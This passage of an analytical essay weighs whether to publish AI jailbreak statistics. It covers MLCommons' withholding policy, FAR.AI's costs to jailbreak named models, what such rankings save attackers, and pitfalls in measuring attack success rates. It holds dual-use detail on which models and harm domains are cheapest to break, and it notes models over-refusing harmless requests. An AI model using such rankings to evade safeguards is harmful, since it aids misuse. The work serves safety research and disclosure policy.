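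To estimate that worst case for each type of harm, they consider how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and whether anyone could reverse it. They also ask whether the content has lawful uses, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. The last question matters a lot because a model that gives out more information won't help much if an attacker already knows what to do but can't get the materials.

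A worst-case rule can justify withholding almost anything, because someone can usually imagine a terrible use for a fact. MLCommons limits the rule to realistic harms, but it doesn't specify how probable a harm must be to count as realistic. Two careful reviewers could apply the same questions to the same table and disagree about whether to publish it.

The final condition, which came from a member organisation, is that results this sensitive need margins of error. Without them, a company could lose customers over a difference due only to chance, and a company with weak safeguards could look safe.

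Version 1.0 can't meet this condition for individual systems and types of harm, partly because it has only 24 original requests for each type, which it rewrites repeatedly using different jailbreaks. Suppose a tester does the same with Tarn 2, rewriting 24 requests in ten ways each, and the judge counts 24 of the 240 responses as harmful, a failure rate of 10%. If the 240 results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But a model that refuses one version of a request may be likely to refuse the others. If all ten versions always succeeded or failed together, the tester would have only 24 independent results, and the margin would be about 12 points. A competitor with a failure rate of 18% might then be no worse than Tarn 2.

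The judge makes mistakes too, passing 16.4% of harmful responses and flagging 37.9% of harmless ones in MLCommons' checks. It gives only a yes or a no, without a confidence level, so Maple and colleagues can't include its uncertainty in the margin. They think comparisons between systems are more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same judge scores every system. But they concede that the judge's errors may vary between systems, which also casts some doubt on the overall gaps they do publish by name.

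### Weapons and child sexual exploitation

MLCommons gave two types of harm especially close attention and reached different conclusions. It set a lasting limit on figures about weapons of mass harm because misuse could be catastrophic and hard to contain. The need for specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers to such misuse. A model that supplied the knowledge would remove that barrier, so a table showing which model supplied it most readily could help someone who had everything else they needed.

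Child-safety experts told MLCommons that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons therefore expects to publish these results in future versions, once it can attach margins of error, even though this is the only one of the eleven types of harm whose content has no lawful purpose, which might seem a reason for even stricter treatment.

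An offender could presumably use that table to choose a model, just as a would-be weapon maker could use the other one, so the risk of misuse alone doesn't explain the difference. MLCommons seems to have weighed the benefits of publishing too, even though its stated rule mentions only the worst harm. That was probably sensible, but a consistent policy would also consider the benefits of publishing the weapons figures. Agencies that prepare for biological attacks might want to know which models need the most attention. These agencies are few and identifiable, so MLCommons could show them the figures privately. Many organisations work on child protection, and a public table would reach them more easily.

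Unlike MLCommons, Gray Swan publishes weapons-related figures for named models, as does FAR.AI in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If such figures help attackers, MLCommons' decision to withhold them protects only models that the other publishers haven't covered.

MLCommons has a better reason for caution than they do, however, because all eight systems it tested are open-weight. When Tarn fixes the jailbreak in Tarn 2, last month's failure rate is out of date, but an open-weight model's rate may remain accurate, and useful to an attacker, for as long as people run unpatched copies. By the same reasoning, MLCommons could reasonably publish more detail about closed models when it starts testing them.

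### Public and restricted files in research papers

Individual researchers make similar decisions without a consortium to advise them. For *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of 41 recurring weaknesses in systems built on language models, Schwarz (2025) keeps two sets of files. The public set has the test procedure, scoring rules, summary figures and prompts with the sensitive details removed. The restricted set has the full transcripts, which Schwarz shares with peer reviewers in confidence and with the developers concerned, so they can reproduce the failures and test fixes. In published examples of harmful output, Schwarz replaces the dangerous details with placeholders but keeps the structure, so readers can see the kind of failure.

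In *ADVERSA*, Harry Owiredu-Ashley withholds the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks he tested. He says everything else is public, including the scores and the judges' reasoning. He offers summaries of the two withheld tasks to verified safety researchers and invites anyone who needs the full material for replication to ask him. He did not notify the developers because he had found no new technical flaw.

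But the list of released items also includes the model he trained to write the attack prompts. Keeping the prompts private gives limited protection if readers can download a system that writes more of them. Publishers who restrict part of their evidence need to ask how much of it someone could rebuild from the public part.

A reader who wants to check either study has to ask its author for the restricted files, and the author decides who qualifies. A reader who receives the files has no obvious way to know whether they have changed since the paper was written.

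### Checking evidence that stays private

A cryptographic commitment lets a researcher keep a file private and later show that it hasn't changed. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. The researcher gives out the string now, and an auditor who sees the file later can recompute the string and check that the two match.

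Schwarz offers a commitment of this kind to reviewers and affected developers. *MutMem-V2* (2026), a paper on protecting the memory of AI agents from tampering, similarly releases hashes, file lists and overall results instead of the misinformation used in its tests.

A plain hash works badly for a jailbreak statistic, though, because the statistic has so few possible values. A percentage between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has only 1,001. If Tarn published the hash of its secret failure rate, anyone could quickly hash all 1,001 candidates and see which one matched.

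*ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on verifying tests of AI agents, has a remedy for values that are easy to guess. It adds a secret random number to the calculation:

commitment = HMAC-SHA256ₙ(tag ‖ length of *x* ‖ *x*)

Here *x* is the private record, ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and the tag identifies the kind of record. HMAC-SHA256 hashes the data with a secret key *n*, a new 32-byte number for each record. Guessing the failure rate no longer helps, because an outsider would also have to guess *n*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The auditor receives *x* and *n* and can repeat the calculation.

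With this method, Tarn could publish its overall failure rate of 2% in a system card, along with commitments to the separate rates for each model and type of harm. If someone later misused Tarn 2 to make a chemical weapon, Tarn could show an auditor the 9% rate it had recorded before release. The auditor would know that Tarn hadn't made up a lower number afterwards.

The commitment wouldn't prove that the 9% was correct, because Tarn might have used weak attacks or deleted some embarrassing results before committing. *ClaimReceipt* should make missing runs easier to spot. It publishes identifiers for the test runs, how each one ended, and counts of how much of the test the evidence covers, and it lets auditors see every attempt. An expert would still have to look at the attacks to judge whether they were any good.

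### Reproducibility and gaming

Auditors and commitments let a few chosen people check a result, but scientists usually expect that any competent team can repeat an experiment. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark from 2024, made this a rule by requiring submissions to release their attack material openly, according to Maple and colleagues. It also fixed the list of harmful requests and the test settings so that different teams' results could be compared.

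MLCommons' own experience supports the demand for openness. Its team tried to reproduce the success rates in published papers and sometimes couldn't, partly because researchers had defined success differently. Some counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal, while others required the model to do what the attacker had asked. The team could discover these discrepancies only because the papers disclosed enough for it to attempt a reproduction.

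MLCommons also made a mistake that outsiders could hardly have caught, because MLCommons keeps its list of attacks secret. The group meant to exclude from testing any model that had helped create the attacks, since those attacks may work unusually well against that model. After running the tests, the team discovered that Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight systems tested, had been used to write the prompts for one attack. Qwen's resilience gap may therefore look worse than it should. Maple and colleagues disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade.

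The main argument against publishing test prompts is that developers can train against them, so the test soon stops measuring anything. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a 2025 study of how benchmarks fail, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. Developers who knew exactly how the judge worked could likewise train their models to produce answers that it passes, whether or not those answers were safe.

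This argument supports keeping a benchmark's prompts private, but it is a weak reason to keep anything else private. When Tarn's tester reports a jailbreak, everyone wants Tarn to train its model against it, because users are safer once the prompt stops working. Training becomes a problem only when the same prompt is also meant to test how Tarn 2 handles prompts it has never seen. Publishing a failure rate doesn't create this problem, because it gives Tarn no prompts to train on.

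Secrecy doesn't fully prevent gaming either. The general types of jailbreak are well known, so a developer can train its model to refuse anything that looks like one, even when the underlying request is harmless. This may help explain why three of MLCommons' eight systems gave fewer harmful answers under attack, although Maple and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as models failing to understand the altered prompts. Because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe, they recommend reading resilience scores alongside measures of capability.

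MLCommons took the benchmark's original requests from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts and kept only the jailbroken versions private. It plans to switch to a private set in future versions of the benchmark.

Publishers can also be more open without giving developers the answers in advance. JBDistill, another benchmark, regenerates its prompts so that training on an old set is less useful, while SORRY-Bench restricts access to its data and numbers each version. Maple and colleagues object that neither project weighs the risk of gaming and misuse when deciding what to release. A publisher could combine the two approaches by keeping each set of prompts private until a new set replaces it, then releasing the old one. Other researchers could then check the old results, and developers of closed models would have had time to block the prompts, though the delay would accomplish much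 less for open-weight models.

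## Whether a published figure helps an attacker

A published figure helps an attacker only if it changes what they do or makes it easier. Tarn's overall failure rate of 2% may embarrass the company, but it is no use to someone who wants help with a chemical weapon and already has a Tarn account. That person would have tried Tarn 2 without the figure, and still will.

Tarn's separate rates for chemical weapons, 9% on Tarn 2 and 1% on the smaller model, are a little more useful to an attacker. One who alternates between the models needs about 20 attempts on average, while one who uses only Tarn 2 needs about 11. Knowing the rates therefore saves about nine attempts, provided the attacker is about as good as Tarn's testers.

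Economists call this the value of information, which is how much less a decision costs someone when they have the information. FAR.AI's search costs allow a rough dollar estimate of it for real models.

### What a ranking saves

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automated random search at about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the report puts the cost at over $14,200.

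Seeing FAR.AI's ranking could save money for an attacker who has its search tools and would be content to jailbreak any of the four models. For now, this example treats the costs as fixed, so that $58 always buys a jailbreak on Grok. An attacker who hasn't seen the results and spends equally on all four models succeeds after spending $58 on each, or $232 in total. One who has seen the ranking spends only $58, all of it on Grok, and saves $174.

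| What the attacker has | Cost of a universal jailbreak on any of the four models | Cost on Claude Fable 5 specifically |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools only | $232 | Over $14,200 |
| Search tools and the ranking | $58 | Over $14,200 |
| A published method that works on Grok 4.5 | Almost nothing | Over $14,200 |
| A published method that works on Claude Fable 5 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The ranking saves an attacker three-quarters as much as a working method for Grok would, but both sums are small because Grok is so cheap to break. Few people capable of a serious attack would give up for lack of $174. The gap is much larger for strong models. A working method for Claude Fable 5 would save over $14,200, while the ranking saves nothing for an attacker who needs that model specifically. An attacker with a working method also doesn't need the search tools, while one with only the ranking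 still does.

Suppose an attacker wants to break any one of *n* models, and the weakest costs *c* to break. An attacker who doesn't know which is weakest and spends equally on all of them will spend *nc*, so a ranking saves (*n* − 1)*c*. If the weakest of four models cost $14,200 to break and the others far more, the ranking would save $42,600. The saving grows with the strength of the weakest model, so rankings could become more useful to attackers as safeguards improve, and a publisher who is right to name the weakest model today might have to reconsider in a few years.

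FAR.AI's costs are averages, and a lucky attacker will pay less. If every dollar spent on a model has the same chance of producing a jailbreak, and the two strongest models never break, the average cost of spreading the money equally is

4 ÷ (1/58 + 1/278) ≈ $192

This is lower than $232 because about one time in six the attacker breaks Gemini before Grok. The ranking then saves $134 on average.

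### Bans, tools and types of harm

Failed attempts also risk getting an attacker caught. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a refused attacker moving from model to model until they give up, find a weak one, or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them. In the fixed-cost example, the attacker without the ranking spends half their money on the two best-protected models. The ranking lets them avoid those companies, and someone who fears arrest more than expense might value that at far more than $174.

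Gleave doubts that account bans currently deter many people. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard, he points out that resellers make new accounts cheap, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If each of the four companies required customers to spend at least $100 per account, an attacker without the ranking would pay $400 for four accounts and one with it would pay $100, so the ranking would save $300. A measure that makes attacks more expensive can therefore also make the ranking more valuable, although an attacker with the ranking still pays more than before.

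The dollar figures also apply only to attackers who have FAR.AI's tools. Someone searching by hand mostly spends time rather than money. If breaking the weakest model took them 20 hours, spending that long on each of four models would take 80, so the ranking would save 60 hours. That might determine whether an amateur persists. But amateurs can presumably also learn which models are easy to break from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says anyone can find the building blocks of some of its jailbreaks in about 15 minutes.

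Experts have less use for the ranking. When FAR.AI's specialists put together 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks on Grok, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. Someone that skilled would probably break Grok within a couple of tries and learn how weak it was without the ranking.

Figures for each type of harm are more useful to attackers than an overall ranking, because most attackers want help with something specific. FAR.AI's announcement describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one of five domains. Their specialists found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5. Someone planning a biological attack who relied on the overall ranking would start with Grok and might waste much effort on it. Someone planning a cyberattack would pay less than the headline figure of $58, since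 a universal jailbreak for that domain costs about $24.

The results of a crude test can also guide a skilled attacker. The ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini ranked almost identically by success rate under random attacks and expert attacks, with a correlation of 0.93. This supports MLCommons' decision to be most cautious about figures broken down by system and type of harm, at least where the harm is catastrophic.

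Even a detailed ranking leaves out information attackers need. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help. The model that was cheapest to break might give worse instructions than one that cost more to break.

### What theories of disclosure predict

Security experts argued about publishing flaws long before chatbots existed. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, the legal scholar Swire (2004) contrasted the computer experts' saying that there is no security through obscurity with the military saying that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he tried to work out when each saying is right. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a Shostack + Friends blog post, calls his model semi-mathematical because he rates each factor as high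 or low without assigning numbers.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, summarise Peter Swire's main contrast, which is between software whose code anyone can read and an army's minefield. Openness suits the software because its flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of them can fix them. It doesn't suit the minefield because publishing a map would help the enemy a lot and bring the army little useful advice from outsiders.

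One of Swire's factors is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A soldier who tests a minefield may not get a second try, but someone who sends a harmful request to a chatbot sees at once whether it worked and can send another within seconds. A company therefore can't do much to hide how often its model refuses, which makes a secret refusal rate more like the software case than the minefield.

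Monitoring is a form of surveillance, where Swire thought secrecy helps a great deal, according to Shostack + Friends. A user of Tarn 2 usually can't tell whether Tarn's staff have noticed their misuse and are gathering evidence. If Tarn published that its monitoring misses 60% of misuse in biology, attackers would learn something they couldn't easily find out for themselves. Companies therefore have a better reason to withhold monitoring detection rates than jailbreak success rates, even though people might call both jailbreak statistics.

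Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's comparison of computer and physical security because people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice when someone hacks them. Jailbreaks are often similar to hacks in this way, because the attacker knows about a success before the company does. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, also criticized Swire, objecting that supporters of disclosure had never proposed revealing every detail. Publishing a failure rate without the attack method is the kind of partial disclosure he had in mind.

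Shevlane and Dafoe also describe work by Shapiro and Siegel on when governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. The answer depends on how likely the terrorists are to have the information already, and on whether publishing it would help the government find and fix weaknesses. By the first test, a ranking of chatbots is fairly safe to publish. The second test favours publication only if a poor ranking leads companies to improve their safeguards, since the ranking itself doesn't show engineers how to fix them.

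Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers scientific research in general. To judge how much a publication helps attackers, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another, and whether they could understand and apply it. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. For a ranking of models by how easy they are to jailbreak, these are probably people who can jailbreak a weak model with some work but lack the tools or time to compare several. Learning that Grok is the easiest doesn't help someone who can't jailbreak even Grok.

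Shevlane and Dafoe think publishers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, and ignore the argument, which publishers often make, that somebody else would have released the same information. On that view, MLCommons should decide whether to publish its weapons figures by asking whether the public would be safer if every tester published such figures, not by pointing out that Gray Swan publishes similar ones.

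Publishing a flaw helps defenders more if a good fix exists and can easily reach everyone. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and distribute the patch automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. It let anyone with an ordinary key to a building work out the master key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks one building at a time. Locksmiths accused the researcher, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible.

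They expected AI research to be more like the locks than software, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits that nobody can patch. In one case they cite, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good in a significant share of cases.

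That conclusion only partly applies to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI as a tool for attacking society, when researchers were debating whether to release models that could write fake news. A jailbreak is a flaw in a product that a company controls, so Tarn can change Tarn 2's safeguards on its own servers for every customer at once, much as a website's owner can.

### What happened when software flaws became public

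Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They picked 328 software flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, each flaw was secret, published without a patch, or published with one. A flaw counted as published once someone had described it in an advisory or on a public forum, sometimes with working attack code. The study didn't separate the effect of the code from that of the description, and it didn't look at statistics about products.

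They first compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. This estimate appears to contain a sign error. Average daily attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the results table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting that entry reduces the estimate to about 0.25, which is less than the reported standard error of 0.33.

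Their second method, a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time, gives a smaller increase of 0.11 attacks a day after publication and a further 0.17 after a patch. Arora and colleagues think attackers learn from patches and count on many users being slow to install them. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if there was a patch and 40 days if there wasn't. But a third method, which adjusts for the time since publication, found that patching a known flaw prevented about 31 attacks a day, which is hard to reconcile with the honeypots' average of less than one attack a day per flaw.

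All three methods suggest that publishing a flaw without a patch increases attacks, but none reliably measures by how much. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and counting attacks doesn't measure the damage they did.

Arora, Telang and two co-authors reported in 2005 that early disclosure also led software vendors to release patches sooner. They used records from a commercial database and from CERT, a US centre that collects reports of flaws and issues warnings. The disclosures were again of individual flaws, so a vendor knew exactly what it had to fix.

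*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) is the largest of these studies, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. It compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws reported privately to software or security companies first. Attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms after immediate disclosure, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. The effect was larger in periods when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff.

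In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham attribute the earlier end to defenders, who also heard about the flaws sooner and took countermeasures. They don't conclude that private reporting is better. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, their earlier paper, drew on the same number of firms and found slightly fewer attacks in total after immediate disclosure. Both papers study when details of individual flaws are published, and neither tests what happens if they never are.

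If publicly announcing a specific flaw left the number of attacks roughly unchanged, publishing a percentage that describes no flaw would probably add few attacks. This comparison is less reassuring for rankings, because they show attackers which product to target, not how to break into it as an advisory does. None of these researchers studied whether attackers moved to a product after it was ranked weakest.

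### How jailbreaks spread

Jailbreak prompts circulate among users whether or not companies publish anything. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of prompts that people share online, found that most appeared first on the forum site Reddit or the chat platform Discord. They reached dedicated websites last, after an average of 23 days. One family of prompts took longer to spread from Discord, reaching websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. People who had it asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

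Those people evidently thought, with good reason, that publicity would help the company more than it would help other attackers. Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated versions. This is some evidence that a working prompt becomes less useful to attackers once it is public, although the general technique may still work.

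Attackers also produce their own statistics. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024 and ranked jailbreak prompts by votes. Logged-in users voted for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and could change their votes later, so a prompt's total roughly showed how well it had worked over time. Attackers apparently found these figures useful enough to maintain. But the site ranked prompts rather than models and supplied each prompt with its score, so a visitor could use the top entry immediately. A company's published failure rate doesn't give attackers a prompt to use.

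Neither study shows how many more people attempted jailbreaks after a prompt became public or rose in the ranking. Votes and posts record what people shared, and most people who copied a prompt probably never voted on it.

### Where the comparison with software fails

When someone discloses a software flaw, the potential victims can often protect themselves, for instance by installing a patch or switching off the program until one is available. Learning that Tarn 2 is easy to jailbreak doesn't help the potential victims of a chemical attack protect themselves. Only Tarn can act on the news directly, and customers and regulators can only put pressure on Tarn. Publishing a jailbreak figure may therefore lack some of the defensive benefit that Mitra and Ransbotham observed.

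Closed models have an advantage over ordinary software because customers don't have to install fixes. Arora and colleagues saw attacks increase after a patch because many users hadn't installed it yet. Tarn changes the safeguards on its own servers, so attackers get no such period to exploit after the change. However, the change may not fully stop the jailbreak, whereas a software patch usually removes the flaw completely.

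With open-weight models the comparison breaks down. In Arora and colleagues' model of an attacker's decision, the expected number of successful attacks is

*k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*)

where *k* is the number of attacks, *n* is the fraction of computers with the flaw and *θ* is the fraction of systems that users have patched. As more users install the patch, *θ* rises and attacking becomes less worthwhile. But a person who misuses an open-weight model runs their own copy and has no reason to patch it. For that copy, *θ* stays at zero for as long as they keep the file. The position resembles the master-key locks, except that here the attacker owns the lock.

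A published failure rate for an open-weight model may be of little use to attackers, even though it stays accurate, because these models are all easy to break. Gleave says FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and never needed more than a few hours to break one. If each of four models takes at most three hours, a ranking can save an attacker at most nine hours. An attacker who can alter the weights may not even need a jailbreak.

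Such an attacker would gain more from learning which open-weight model scores highest on knowledge of chemistry or biology. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report such results, but an attacker could use them to choose which model to download, and that choice would remain good until someone released a more capable one. Publishers of open-weight results should therefore worry more about detailed scores for dangerous knowledge than about failure rates. However, attackers can already get a rough answer from general science benchmarks, so publishing these scores may add only modest harm.

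### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could measure the effect of publishing figures by randomising when they come out. An outside tester would privately measure several models' failure rates on several types of harm. For each combination of model and harm, a random draw would decide whether the tester published the rate immediately or six months later. Each developer would count the jailbreak attempts for each type of harm every week, using the same classifier throughout so that a change in the classifier didn't look like a change in behaviour. The effect of publication would be the change in attempts where the figures were public, minus the change where they weren't.

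Suppose two models each get 1,000 jailbreak attempts a week, and then one model's jailbreak rate is published. Attempts rise to 1,300 a week on that model and 1,100 on the other. The simple estimate is that publication caused 200 extra attempts. But perhaps both models would have had 1,200 attempts anyway, and publication only moved 100 of them from the other model to the one with the public rate. In that case, publication added nothing to the total of 2,400. Researchers would therefore have to report the total across all the companies as well as the difference between models, and they would still miss anyone who moved to an open-weight model.

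A newspaper story about a weak chatbot would probably also lead curious journalists and hobbyists to test it, and a simple count would include their attempts as attacks. Developers could reduce this error by separately counting accounts that got past the safeguards and then asked several related harmful questions, which few people do out of curiosity. This number also matters more than the number of attempts, because a failed attempt does no damage.

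The tester could add a third group, for which it published the general class of technique along with the rate. Comparing all three groups would show how much each extra level of detail helps attackers. It would be wise to start with less dangerous subjects, such as fraud, and leave out weapons until the tester had early results. These findings might not fully apply to weapons, since someone building a weapon is likely to be more patient than someone writing scam emails.

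An easier test could use existing records. On July 29, 2026, FAR.AI published its ranking, which named Grok 4.5 as the easiest of the four models to break and cyberattacks as its weakest area. If xAI kept its logs, it could check whether attempts to get help with cyberattacks rose in August, and by more than attempts in biology, where Grok did much better. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could run the same comparison on their own models. Data from one release can't separate the ranking's effect from everything else that happened that month, but a large jump at xAI alone, concentrated in cyberattacks, would be hard to explain otherwise.

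## What a success rate in testing measures

A ranking of models is useful to a customer or an attacker only if the success rates behind it measure the same thing, and often they don't. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one group of attacks with two automated judges and got success rates of 96.0% and 2.7%.

The basic formula is

attack success rate = *h* ÷ *N*

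where *N* is the number of attempts in the test and *h* is the number that the judge counts as having produced harmful output. Many researchers count requests instead, and treat a request as a success if any attempt at it works. Suppose a tester puts ten harmful requests to Tarn 2, tries each one 20 times, and gets two harmful answers, to different requests. The tester has succeeded in 1% of attempts (2 of 200) but on 20% of requests (2 of 10). Papers call both figures an attack success rate.

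Two rates are comparable only if the testers used the same requests, attacks and judge, and allowed the same number of attempts. They must also have tested the same kind of system, either the bare model or the full product with its classifiers. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), sets two broader conditions. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must estimate them accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, no matter how many patients it enrolled. The team found similar mismatches in well-known jailbreak papers.

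### Repeated attempts

Tarn's smaller model fails in 1% of attempts on chemical weapons. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 99% over 500. But an average success rate of 1% can also mean that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do.

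| Attempts at each request | Requests broken if every attempt has a 1% chance | Requests broken if one in 100 always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases, which call for different defences. If every request has a small chance of succeeding, Tarn needs to stop people from trying hundreds of times, perhaps by closing accounts after repeated refusals. If one request always works, Tarn needs to find and fix that gap, and repeated attempts won't help an attacker who wants something else.

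Real models fall in between. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two of Meta's Llama 2 models under 49 settings, and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. Under most settings, about 20% of answers counted as harmful. But when settings made the answers more varied, more requests got at least one harmful answer, because more of them had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

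Unequal numbers of attempts can make one attack look much better than another. In a 2023 paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, researchers reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a leading alternative. They had made 392 attempts at each request with their own method and only one with the alternative. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the figures don't show which method was better.

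Repeated tries may also explain much of a jailbreak method's apparent effectiveness. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model the same unmodified requests 50 times each, with its settings adjusted to vary the answers, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model in about as many tries, though with a slightly different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports the best of many tries to show first that their method beats repeating the plain request.

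Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 unmodified requests. Llama 2 refused all of them on the first try. After 100 tries at each, half of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer according to one automated judge, and about 42% had according to an informal check by hand. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. But these were small, old models with no outer safeguards. A company that watches for repeated refusals could cut off an attacker well before the hundredth try.

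They also showed that changing the test rules can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an open-weight model, one attack had a success rate of 64% and another had 32%. When the team limited both to five answers per request, the first attack's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. The new rules also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of answers may explain only part of the reversal.

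Testers can also require a jailbreak prompt to work more than once before counting it as a success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit found in *The Great Pretender* (2026) that this could lower the success rate by up to 30 percentage points. The stricter rate should matter more to someone who needs many answers, for example to build a weapon, than to someone who needs only one.

The formula also helps compare figures from different trackers. Gray Swan's lowest prompt-injection figure, 2.3% within 15 attacks, would be about 0.16% per attack if the attacks were independent. That is far below the 1.4% it reports for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons in a single attempt, although the two published figures look similar. The conversion adjusts for the number of attempts, but the figures are still hard to compare because they measure different kinds of attack.

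### Refusing, answering and helping

Early jailbreak researchers often searched each answer for stock phrases of refusal and counted the attack as a success if they found none. But a model can fail to refuse without giving any useful help, for example by rambling or changing the subject. In 2024, a scoring method called StrongREJECT addressed this by asking how useful the answer was. Nguyen and colleagues give its formula as

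score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) ÷ 8

where *r* is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and *s* and *c* are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer was. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both scales. A vague answer rated 2 and 3 scores 0.375, while a detailed one rated 5 and 4 scores 0.875.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests, for 150 cases per attack. They compared three ways of judging whether an attack succeeded: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The table shows results for three of the attacks and the average of all eight.

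| | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, which uses translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Attack B | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Attack C | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Attack A was the most successful of the eight by the first two methods and the least successful by the third. When the team read 50 of one model's answers to it, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

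These results don't establish that the StrongREJECT column is correct and the others are wrong. Nobody checked that judge against independent human labels, and the language model behind it also wrote the prompts for attack C, which it rated the most successful. The classifier counted no successes for attack B and many for attack A, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient.

The right definition of success also depends on the type of harm. MLCommons scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on how much practical help it gives. For nine of its eleven types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. This makes sense for hate speech, because the words themselves do the damage. But for weapons, it puts an answer that approves of an attack and gives no practical help in the same category as working instructions. MLCommons' published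 rates combine both kinds of answer, so readers can't tell what share of the unsafe answers about weapons would have helped anyone.

### Errors by the judge

Even with a clear definition, a judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is *α*, the judge catches a share *T* of harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share *F* of safe ones, then on average

reported rate = *T* × *α* + *F* × (1 − *α*)

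Suppose Tarn's true rate is 1%, and its judge catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. The reported rate is 0.95% from harmful answers plus 2.97% from safe ones, or about 3.9%. About three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms, because there are 99 safe answers for every harmful one. If Tarn halved its true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only to about 3.5%, and a customer might conclude the company had achieved little.

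Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 95% of requests within 100 attempts, because one mistake per request would be enough. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many answers.

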